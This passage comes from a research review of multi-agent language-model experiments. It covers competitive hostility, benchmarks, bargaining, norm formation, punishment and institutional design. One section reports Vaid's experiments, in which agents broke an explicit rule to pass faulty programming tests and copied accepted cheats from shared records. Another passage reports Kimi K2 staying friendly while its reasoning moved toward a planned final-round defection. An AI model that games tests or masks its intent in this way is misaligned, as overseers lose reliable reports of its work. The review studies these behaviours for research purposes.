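The table gives the average of the four ratings as "hostility", next to a measure of quality. Factuality runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well search results supported an answer's claims.

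| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | One winner | One winner and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search questions | Hostility | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| | Accuracy | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Research proposals | Hostility | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Hostility | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Competition made the agents more hostile in all three tasks, especially in the two without a correct answer. The average understates the change because it includes sycophancy, which stayed rare. In the essays, puffery rose from 0.50 to 1.80 and incendiary tone from 0.24 to 1.62. Groups of ten models showed a similar pattern.

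The fair judge scored each proposal on criteria such as feasibility and novelty, and gave advice after every round. This reduced hostility and improved factuality but halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the speculative guesses that these questions require.

A biased judge, which praised one agent whatever it wrote, made the agents less aggressive but much more sycophantic.

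Letting the agents vote out the worst proposal lowered hostility about as much as the fair judge did. But they usually voted out Claude Opus 4 first, and it had been the most incendiary debater, so its absence may explain part of the drop. The votes also became more strategic. Between the first and third rounds of the essay debates, the average rating for openly wanting to win rose from 0.05 to 0.80, and the rating for scapegoating (blaming others to protect oneself) rose from 0.08 to 0.42.

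The competitive prompt introduced a single winner and a threat of removal at the same time, so the study cannot separate the effects of ordinary rivalry from those of fear of elimination. A version in which the losers score nothing but stay in would separate them. Every group also mixed several models, so without single-model groups for comparison, it isn't clear whether Claude tends to be incendiary or was reacting to Gemini's and Grok's boasting.

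### What three benchmarks score

Several benchmarks promise to measure competition, but their main scores capture only parts of it.

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from OpenAI and Meta in six settings, of which only bargaining and Werewolf involve opposing goals. In Werewolf, all the villagers ran on the model under test and all the werewolves on GPT-4o, so models were mixed between teams but not within them. Keeping the opponent fixed makes the villagers' scores comparable across the tested models, but only for games against GPT-4o.

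The Werewolf score depends on how well the villagers do at tasks such as protecting key players and voting out werewolves. Zhu and colleagues chose the villagers because that side depends more on teamwork, so the score reflects cooperation against an enemy more than skill at deceiving one. Llama 3.3 70B scored 36 out of 100, and the other four models scored between 13 and 20. In bargaining, all five scored between 72 and 74, so that test barely distinguishes them. The researchers announce a separate competition score, but their main results list only task success and coordination. They also note that the benchmark doesn't fully capture negotiations among several parties or repeated strategic play.

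*BattleAgentBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a tank game in which agents attack each other's bases, sometimes in teams. The model under test always faced Yi-1.5-9B, a small open model, and earned five points for each hit on a base and one for each hit on another player or a computer-controlled tank.

The score subtracts nothing for the hits that a model's own side takes, so it does not measure relative performance. A model can also raise its score by shooting computer-controlled tanks and ignoring its rivals. In the stages with several teams, eight of the 11 models scored higher when agents could not send messages, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 7.2 points with messages and 4.9 without. Each stage was run only three to five times, so some of these differences may be noise.

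In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) paired each of 11 models with every type of opponent in their pool, which also included simple programs such as tit-for-tat. They ran 24 games, with 50 episodes for each pairing and condition. This design is much closer to cross-play than those of the other two benchmarks. Each model received separate scores for its actions, its written reasoning and its messages, and a language model scored the reasoning and messages.

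Scoring an agent's reasoning separately from its messages and actions can reveal exploitation before it happens. In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last. Its messages stayed friendly, but the rating for self-interest in its reasoning rose from 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Its 90% cooperation rate alone would have made it look trustworthy. Xie and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its decisions.

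M3-Bench's main results average over opponents, so they don't show which models gained at whose expense. The benchmark also includes an auction in which the bidders can talk to each other and collude. Collusion harms the seller, so an overall score for the bidders' behaviour is no substitute for recording how much less the seller received.

### Trade between stronger and weaker agents

None of these scores shows who gains when a stronger model trades with a weaker one. The Cournot experiment included mixed pairs, but it reports one tier per pair rather than each model's profit.

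A bargaining experiment can measure exploitation directly. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and it costs the seller $60, so a sale creates $40 for the two to share. Two copies of a weaker model always agree on $80 and get $20 each. When a stronger model is the seller, it gets the weaker model to pay $92, but a quarter of their negotiations fail because the seller holds out too long.

| | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
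|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker seller, weaker buyer | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Stronger seller, weaker buyer | $24 | $6 | $30 |

The weaker buyer loses $14, of which $4 goes to the stronger seller and $10 is lost in failed negotiations. Averaging only the completed sales would put the seller's gain at $32 and leave out the $10 loss.

Each model should play both roles here too. Running two copies of the stronger model against each other would also show whether they reach agreement more reliably or waste even more on hard bargaining.

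A trade can also harm people who take no part in it. If the item is a discarded battery that the buyer will burn, both traders can gain while the neighbours lose. In a larger market, a stronger seller may take customers from other sellers. An experiment should therefore record the payoffs of everyone in the market, including those who never traded.

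## Testing whether a shared behaviour is a norm

Sellers in a market may all charge the same high price because each fears that the others would retaliate against a price cut, or because each has separately found that this price earns it the most. Only the first case could be a norm, but the prices look the same in both. A researcher can tell them apart by removing the sellers' ability to retaliate and seeing whether the high price lasts.

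### Three tests of behaviour

Anagnou and Salge build their definition of a norm on interventions like this. They adapt it from Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *In search of animal normativity*, who wanted to look for norms in animals without first deciding which mental abilities norms require. A pattern is a norm if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. **Regularity.** Does the behaviour come to vary less across the population?
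2. **Social maintenance.** Does the pattern disappear if agents can no longer reward or punish each other?
3. **Multiple equilibria.** Do populations that start in similar conditions settle on different patterns?

The second test assumes that agents act as if they care about something, such as points, and that other agents can affect it. Westra and colleagues interpret reward and punishment broadly, so praise, gossip and refusing to cooperate all count. Merely copying another agent does not count as either. People keep following some norms after enforcement ends, so a pattern that is no longer enforced still qualifies as a norm if the same community once enforced it.

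Sharecropping, in which a labourer pays the landowner with part of the harvest, illustrates the third test. In a survey of over 300 Indian villages, nearly everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The risk of a bad harvest helps explain why people sharecrop, but it doesn't explain how they divide the harvest.

| Case | Less variation? | Depends on reward or punishment? | Different outcomes in similar conditions? |
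|---|---|---|---|
| Speed race between trading firms | Yes | Yes, slower firms lose profits | No |
| Price-setting algorithms | Yes | Probably, they punish price cuts | Yes |
| Naming game, smaller populations | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |
| Naming game, very large populations | Yes | Uncertain | No |

Trading firms compete to react first to price changes. A new cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Firms invest in speed only because their rivals do, so the pressure is social. But the race fails the third test, because no firm can punish another for being fast and every market of this type ends up near the limit of current technology.

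In a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the price-setting algorithms learned by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer price cuts with temporary price wars. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. A direct version of the second test would hide rivals' past prices from each algorithm, so that none could respond to a cut.

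Anagnou and Salge count the convention in the naming game as a norm because agents lose points if their words do not match. The convention fails the third test in very large populations, where Flint and colleagues found that agents settle on the same word every time.

The naming game may also fail the second test. Anagnou and Salge judge that it passes because agents can affect each other's points, but their judgement doesn't rest on an experiment in which the convention collapsed once the points were removed. In experiments by Tanaka and by Minegishi and colleagues, populations moved towards a single name without any rewards. Those games also differed in other ways, so settling the question requires letting a population agree on a name, then no longer awarding points and checking whether the agreement lasts.

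Conformity alone does not show that a shared behaviour is a norm. In one experiment that Anagnou and Salge discuss, models often dropped a correct answer after reading that several other participants had all given the same wrong one. The other participants were only lines of text, so they could not react to the model. In another experiment, five of six models conformed more when others might judge them, for example when a vote was public instead of secret. If real agents did the judging, this tendency could develop into a norm.

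### Norms as expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defends a rival view in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On this view, a rule is a social norm if enough people know that it applies and prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they ought to follow it too. Some people also need to believe that others may punish or reward them.

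Bicchieri objects that a purely behavioural account cannot distinguish a norm of fairness from everyone's habit of brushing their teeth. The second test separates the two, because people would keep brushing even if nobody could react. The Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, are a harder case. They reportedly mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would later have to repay. Their norm of returning favours explains this secrecy, but an observer would rarely see anyone return a favour, so the first test has little to measure.

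The behavioural view has a practical advantage, because researchers disagree about the psychology of norms even in humans. Some theories say that people have a built-in motivation to punish strangers who break rules, while others treat such punishment as a side issue. The two views also look for different evidence:

| Observation | Behavioural view | Expectations view |
|---|---|---|
| Agents punish those who deviate, and the punished agents change their behaviour | Strong evidence of a norm | Supports a norm, but norms can exist without punishment |
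| Agents conform more when others can see them | Evidence that reactions matter | Suggests that some conform only for fear of sanctions |
| An agent stops conforming when told that others have stopped, or no longer expect it to conform | Not required | Central evidence |
| Agents agree on a name in the naming game | A norm, if it passes the tests | A convention, because following it costs nobody anything |

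Researchers can gather both kinds of evidence with language models, because they can change what an agent believes about the others by editing one sentence of its prompt.

### Metanorms and the cost of punishing

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that enforcing a norm through punishment leaves the punisher worse off but benefits the whole group, so each agent would prefer to leave it to others. Robert Axelrod suggested in 1986 that groups can solve this problem with a metanorm, a norm about enforcing other norms. For example, agents might punish those who fail to punish cheats.

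*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) looked for metanorms in groups of seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent took a test worth 50 points on average, and could cheat to gain about 30 more. All seven agents then saw who had cheated. In the discussion that followed, any agent could give up 20 of its own points to take 90 from another.

With these payoffs, and at most one punishment per cheat, an agent gains by cheating if the chance of punishment is below 30/90, or one third. An agent that punishes a cheat loses 20 points and gains nothing in that round. Under a metanorm, others also punish agents that let cheats off. An agent that does nothing then keeps its 20 points but risks losing 90, so it does better to punish if the chance of that loss is above 20/90, or about 22%. But punishing an agent that let a cheat off also takes 20 points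 from the punisher, so the metanorm needs enforcement too.

The researchers ran ten discussions among agents prompted to be both bold and vengeful. In two, nearly every agent cheated, and agents that punished cheating were punished for disrupting order. In two others, a cheat retaliated against an honest agent for punishing another cheat. Two more had no punishments.

Horiguchi and colleagues say that their agents developed a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish cheating. But in the cases they describe, the agents attacked those who did punish. The agents were still reacting to enforcement, but in a way that protects cheats. A researcher could test for the metanorm by comparing how often agents punish a bystander who saw cheating and did nothing with how often they punish one who saw no cheating. The prompt also included an instruction to be vengeful, so some punishment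 was likely whatever norms the agents had.

In a separate experiment, the agents' personalities evolved over 40 generations. Cheating stayed common in one of five trials, while cheats quickly disappeared in two others. This hints at multiple equilibria, though each trial began with different, randomly chosen personalities.

A model may also understand metanorms without enforcing them. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) proposes testing whether models can predict how a rule-breaker and the onlookers will feel, and who will step in. This measures social reasoning, not whether agents will give up some of their own payoff to punish anyone.

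### Norms that agents write themselves

In most of these games, the prompt tells agents how actions lead to payoffs. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, instead made ten agents work this out while fishing from a shared lake. In each round, an agent:

1. chooses a fishing effort from 0 to 1, after seeing the others' efforts and payoffs;
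2. may punish one other agent;
3. revises its own strategy and proposes a policy for the community;
4. votes on the proposals, and the winning policy appears in everyone's next prompt.

Agents need a fixed amount of fish per round. A run ends when the stock collapses, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds. The researchers tested seven models, each in its own society, with ten runs per condition. Agents started with either a selfish strategy, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", or an altruistic one.

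When fish regrew quickly, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, and the mix of selfish and altruistic agents for only 2%. DeepSeek-R1 societies lasted significantly longer than all others and often reached round 50, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o societies typically ended near round 30. Societies of smaller models often lasted longer if they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. When fish regrew slowly, the choice of model accounted for only 6% of the variation.

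The sample policies in the 2025 preprint suggest that GPT-4o lowered its effort targets slowly, although Gupta and colleagues say it kept them essentially unchanged. DeepSeek-R1's policy cut effort from 1.0 to 0.6 within ten rounds, and GPT-4o's reached 0.6 by round 30.

The researchers also removed parts of the system for three of the models:

| What agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
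| Vote on a shared policy, but not learn from others' results | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23 |
| Learn from others' results, but not vote | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

The figure for "both" is not in the paper, but it can be calculated from the overall average of 21.0 if that average covers all four versions equally. Voting therefore seems to have helped, while learning from successful agents added little and may have done harm, perhaps because agents copied whoever had recently caught the most.

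These results do not establish that the policies were norms. Agents' strategies within a society were often similar, but every agent had the same winning policy in its prompt. The researchers switched off punishment only in simulations with simple programs, where the stock then collapsed sooner. They kept punishment in every simulation with language models, so they did not run the second test on those. For the third test, they would need to check whether societies running the same model adopted different policies in different runs.

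The preprint also lists the cost of punishing as zero. If this applied to the language models too, they gave up nothing by punishing, so their willingness to punish is weak evidence that they would do it at a loss to themselves.

Researchers should be similarly cautious about verbal enforcement. *MoltNet* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where posts for minting digital tokens had spread into unrelated communities. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 communities that had received these posts and discussed them, and in 30 of the 60 that had discussed them without receiving any. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions were more likely than other posts to draw objections. Neither result shows that the agents responsible changed their behaviour. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may apologise and carry on, so researchers should measure what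 it does afterwards.

### How cheating spreads between agents

A pattern can emerge without a leader and still be harmful. Vaid studied one such pattern, in which agents break an explicit rule to pass a faulty programming test. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, but this total counts an agent again in each round it plays, so the number of separate agents is closer to 12,000. About 80% of the total ran on gpt-5.6-luna.

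The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. The other agents saw the code six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but were not told whether it had been accepted. On one programming problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

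The gap between 44% and 2% may overstate the influence of neighbours. In some networks, the honest agents posted warnings, which lowered cheating to 12%. Agents in those networks had both fewer cheating neighbours and more reason not to cheat. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule, so the spread also depends heavily on the task.

Vaid's experiments with planted records are better evidence of cause, because they changed only what an agent saw:

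| What the shared record contained | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same record without labels | 88% |
| The same record without the sentence explaining how acceptance works | 81% |
| The accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |

In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, and they often gave it as their reason. Another is that agents learn a working method from the record. The high rate of cheating without labels suggests that the method matters a great deal.

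### Whether the cheating was a norm

The result of the first test depends on the experiment. For a behaviour that an agent either shows or does not, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of agents that show it. As cheating in the silent networks rose from 11% to 30%, the variance grew from 0.10 to 0.21, so behaviour became less uniform, at least within the few rounds that Vaid ran. In teams with labelled records, nearly all agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, which is a clear regularity.

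The second test gives little support for a norm. In most experiments a program assigned the labels, so agents were not rewarding each other. Cheating remained common when Vaid removed the labels, and it spread through networks that never had any. The cheating looks more like copying than social maintenance.

The habit also carried over to a new problem, but much less to a new agent. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

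On the third test, Vaid showed that agents behave very differently after seeing honest work than after seeing an accepted cheat. But Vaid planted those records, so the populations did not start in similar conditions. A better test would use the teams that began with empty records, in which 33% of agents cheated in the first round. If agents chose independently at that rate, about one in five teams of four would begin without a cheat, compared with about one in 550 teams of 16. Small teams could therefore diverge by chance, while nearly all large teams would start with a cheat to copy. The result of the third test might depend on group size, as in the naming game.

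Vaid calls the pattern a descriptive norm, meaning behaviour that people adopt because others do. Bicchieri uses the term similarly but distinguishes it from a social norm. For cheating to be a social norm, agents would also have to believe that others think they *ought* to cheat, not just that they may. On either view, the evidence so far shows that cheating spreads from agent to agent, but not that it is a social norm. The two discussions in which GPT-4 agents punished the punishers come closer to a harmful norm, because the members defended cheating.

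Whether agents are following an enforced norm or copying each other affects how to stop a harmful pattern. If punishment by other members maintains the pattern, removing their power to punish should weaken it. If agents are copying, they need to see fewer examples or be warned in time. In Vaid's teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% did when it was already labelled as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop other agents from copying them.

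## Testing which institutions sustain cooperation and whether they last

The rules of an institution are explicit, so a researcher can change them while keeping the agents and the game the same. Any reliable change in cooperation is then due to the rules. Norms are harder to manipulate because they depend on how agents react to each other, which an experimenter can influence only indirectly. To test whether cooperation under an institution lasts, researchers also need to change the members, the resource or the enforcement while the institution is running.

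### Same agents, same games, different rules

CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this method to six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was told only to maximise its own points. They played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma described earlier and a three-player public goods game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and both receive the lower one. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price also takes $2 from the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.

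The researchers then added one of four kinds of rules:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. A longer version adds the records of that partner's former partners, and so on.
- **Mediation.** Players may hand their decision to a mediator. Everyone knows its plan in advance, and the plan can depend on who else has delegated.
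- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a version, and the agents voted for all the proposals they approved of. Each combination of models, game and rules ran three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. On the payoff scale for cooperation, the averages over the four games were:

| Rules | Equal shares of all models | After selection |
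|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, longer version | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The order of the top three is uncertain because the published margins are 0.14 for repetition, 0.08 for mediation and 0.04 for contracts. All three clearly did better than no rules.

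The last column shows the population after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. The researchers could not calculate this for reputation because partners kept changing. No model learned during these steps. Scores with rules rose because models that handled the rules well earned more and became more common, while GPT-4o, which handled them worst, became rarer.

The average score can be high even when the gains are divided unequally. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues remark that Claude can be too generous when some other players still defect. Claude's score had a wide margin of error (0.289), and the gap between the two models narrowed after selection.

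### How large a payment a contract needs

In the earlier example of a contract in the prisoner's dilemma, a payment of 2 points was enough to make cooperation the better choice. To find the smallest payment that works, suppose a defector pays *t* points to a cooperator. Your payoffs become:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 | *t* |
| **You defect** | 3 − *t* | 1 |

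Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 2 > 3 − *t* and against a defector if *t* > 1. Both conditions reduce to *t* > 1, so any payment above 1 point makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. At exactly 1 point players are indifferent, and below that they do better by defecting. In CoopEval's public goods game, contributing lowers a player's own payoff by a net half a point, so a defector's payment to the others has to exceed 0.5.

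Once both players cooperate, no money changes hands. But the contract still needs an enforcer who can see what each player did and collect the payment if necessary.

The models were fairly good at writing such contracts. Their proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did, 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 94% of the time in the public goods game. The trust game was harder because the two players have different roles, and most models succeeded only 50 to 67% of the time. A group needs only one good proposal if its members vote for it, which partly explains the high score for contracts.

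A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, you earn 2 points by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the other player does not delegate, the mediator defects for you, so you earn the same as if you had defected yourself. Delegating therefore never earns less than defecting. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B nevertheless often failed to delegate, which lowered the score for mediation.

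### Why agents may miss a cooperative equilibrium

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem about games that have a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and another outcome that every player prefers, such as mutual cooperation. Adding any of the four kinds of rules to such a game makes the better outcome's payoffs achievable in a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy at any point, even after an unexpected move. For repetition and the longer version of reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough. CoopEval's 80% is well above the threshold of one half for the prisoner's dilemma. For the shorter version of reputation, the researchers prove the result only for ordinary Nash equilibrium.

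The proof uses a threat. Everyone follows the agreed plan, and if anyone departs from it, all return to the original equilibrium.

However, the theorem shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four kinds of rules. A contract takes effect only if both players accept it, so a player loses nothing by rejecting it if the other player does too. Two selfish players can therefore both reject a contract that would have made them both better off.

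The models also made mistakes, whereas the theorem assumes perfect players. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was always best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In games with reputation, models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, which removes the reason to earn a good record. Reputation also worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

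Tewolde thinks contracts and mediation may work better because agents can easily see how the rules change their incentives, whereas they have to interpret a history of past rounds. This could also explain why the longer records did worse than the shorter ones. But CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each kind of rule, and its agents had no way to agree on what counts as a good reputation. The low scores are evidence against these versions of reputation, and a marketplace with clear ratings might do much better.

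### Prevention and punishment

CoopEval's four families don't include punishment, but other experiments have tested it. In SanctSim, a public goods game by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven agents could choose between a group with sanctions (punishments and rewards) and one without. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o chose the group with sanctions more than 97% of the time, o1-preview 48% and o1-mini 28%. In a similar experiment with people, 93% had chosen it by the end.

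Joining is a poor measure of cooperation, though. OpenAI's o3-mini with medium reasoning effort always joined but contributed only 11 of its 20 tokens.

People in that earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so no tokens are lost, while a punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. But rewards are a weaker incentive. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent loses 1 − 1.6/7 = 0.77 tokens for each token it contributes. A reward of 1 token therefore makes up for contributing 1.3 tokens, while a punishment of 3 cancels the gain from withholding 3.9.

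Adding punishment does not reliably raise contributions among AI agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a public goods experiment in which punishment had helped people cooperate, and found no gain for models of any size tested. Agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next.

A larger comparison also favours prevention. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) ran a marketplace of 18 agents for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. One let agents pay 1 point to deduct 3 from any agent they chose. Another had a court, where a victim paid 1 point to file a complaint and received 3 if the public record supported it. A victim who wins gains 2 points overall, while a private punisher loses 1, so the court gives victims a reason to act. But according to *Guardrails Between Agents*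 (2026), a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than either private punishment or the court. Because a guaranteed trade leaves nothing to punish, nobody has to pay for enforcement.

### When a few AI providers guide everyone

In these experiments, every agent plays for itself. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the company behind the AI as the player. Each company advises a fixed share of a very large population and wants its clients to do well on average. Clients meet at random, follow the advice, and don't know which company advises their partners.

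In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2. If a provider advises a share *p* of the population, a client's partner is also a client of that provider with probability *p*. Advising cooperation therefore raises its clients' average payoff if 2*p* > 1, so a provider that advises more than half of the population recommends cooperation even when the game is played once.

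Suppose one provider has 90% of the population and the other has 10%. The large provider recommends cooperation, and its clients average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 points. The small one recommends defection, and its clients average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Shaki and colleagues prove that the clients of a sufficiently large provider always do worse in games like this. The large provider's clients do better in a coordination game where the majority wins.

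Repeated play can get the small provider to cooperate. The paper proves a folk theorem, a type of result about which outcomes threats can sustain in repeated games. If providers care enough about the future, they can sustain, to a close approximation, any average payoffs that they can jointly produce and that give each provider more than it could guarantee for itself. In the example, full cooperation qualifies because it gives everyone 2 points, while the large provider can guarantee its clients only 1.8 and the small one only 1.

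The difficulty is knowing whom to punish. Providers see how many clients took each action but not who advised them, so if 1% too many defect, several providers could be responsible. The proof solves this by putting one provider at a time under review:

1. The provider under review occasionally changes its advice on purpose, at moments that the others cannot predict.
2. If the total deviation is ever larger than this provider could have caused alone, somebody else must also be deviating, and the review moves on to the next provider.
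3. If the deviations are small enough to be its own but more frequent than its tests would explain, the others punish it for a time.

The theorem assumes that everyone knows the providers' shares and that clients obey and never switch providers. Shaki and colleagues describe it as theory about a possible future rather than a claim about current systems. The theorem covers many mediocre outcomes as well as full cooperation, so, like CoopEval's theorem, it does not predict which will occur.

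### Laws that agents write themselves

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, by Gregory Rehm of Meta, introduces GovSim-SelfGovern, in which the agents make the rules. Five agents share a fishery like GovSim's for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 units of fish per round, and an agent that can't cover this from its catch or savings drops out for good. After fishing, the agents hold a discussion and can propose laws, which they write as short programs. A law can limit catches, impose fines, move savings, spend from a common treasury or expel a member. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows voters its effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round.

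Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs per model in each condition. Three lakes differed in how many fish they could support:

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Catch five agents need | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declining | Falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
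| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Survival here means the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. Expelled members don't count as having starved, so a group that expels members can still count as surviving.

Self-government raised survival by 22.5 percentage points in the abundant lake, or nine more successful runs out of 40. This is encouraging but not firm evidence. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time in a single comparison, but the study made six comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%.

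Under fatal scarcity, the lake could eventually feed only 28 / 7 = 4 agents, so a group without savings had to expel a member or let one starve. Agents proposed expulsions, but across the three lakes only 1.6% of the proposals that named an agent to expel passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. Many were also harsher than necessary. In the scarce lake, 91 of the 118 proposals that named agents would have expelled at least two, and only one of those passed.

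To find out why, the study took one expulsion law and changed only when it would take effect. When the preview named an agent who would be expelled immediately, 8% of voters approved. When the expulsion would happen in a later round, so the preview showed no victim, 55% approved. Most of these voters mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had usually understood the law. Experiments in which agents vote should therefore report exactly what the voters saw.

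Three changes to the scarce lake show where the institution was failing:

- Extended reasoning raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%. All 11 successful groups had expelled members.
- A treasury of 100 units also raised it to 27.5%, and 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.
- Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised it to only 15%, which may be chance.

The treasury was large enough to save every group that fished well. Such a group fell short by at most 35 − 28 = 7 units per round, or 84 over the whole game. But the agents had to pass a law to hand the money out, and 29 of the 40 groups still failed. Many groups did not fish carefully or share the money in time.

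### Principles for designing institutions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared resources successfully, and in 1990 published eight principles that their institutions tended to follow. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) restates them and proposes applying them to AI. The right-hand column gives one way to build each principle into an experiment.

| Ostrom's principle | Possible version for AI agents |
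|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | A list of members, with rules for joining and leaving |
| Rules that fit local conditions | A catch limit that falls when the stock does |
| Users can help change the rules | Agents propose and vote on laws |
| Monitors answer to the users | An elected manager who must stand for re-election |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | A warning first and then growing fines, as in the Cournot market |
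| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | A court with a small filing fee |
| Outside authorities respect self-government | The platform carries out laws that agents pass |
| Layers of organisation in large systems | Teams with their own rules inside a larger market |

Laboratory experiments support some of these ideas. According to *AgentCity* (2026), people in Ostrom's experiments achieved 37% of the best possible result when they could not communicate, and 97 to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own penalties. In Hugo Dante's 2025 replication, five language-model agents reached 100% with agreements and penalties, but failed when they could only talk. Talking alone helped most models in the Hierarchical Game, so this failure may be specific to Dante's models or game.

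Principles drawn from human communities may not apply to AI. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that human institutions often rely on lasting identities and reputations, while an operator can copy, replace or rename an agent. Törnberg therefore wants the person or organisation that runs an agent to be responsible for it. Copies of one model may share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Reviewers should therefore come from different operators and model families where possible.

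Törnberg proposes seven principles and argues that researchers should test them on matched populations, as CoopEval does with its rules. Such tests should measure what a population can achieve separately from whether it stays within the goals and limits people have set, because an institution can improve one and damage the other. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that do research, which applies several of the principles. For instance, agents must review others' work before they can submit their own. Törnberg warns that they might write superficial reviews to meet this requirement, and has not yet published an experiment comparing the journal with other arrangements.

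*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) offers a rival checklist of 16 kinds of institution, derived from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Ruan objects that Ostrom's framework covers particular sets of rules, not whether a whole society has every institution it needs. In OpenClaw, a large network of independently run agents, at most 19% of the functions expected under the checklist were present. Nobody has tested whether adding the missing ones would improve cooperation.

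### Four tests of whether an institution lasts

An institution that works for 12 rounds may depend on its founders, on plentiful resources or on constant enforcement. To test this, a researcher can let a population settle, save its state, and run several copies under different conditions, leaving one unchanged as a control.

| Change | Comparison with the control shows |
|---|---|
| Replace some or all members | Whether newcomers take up the institution |
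| Make the resource scarcer or slower to regrow | Whether the rules still work or the agents adapt them |
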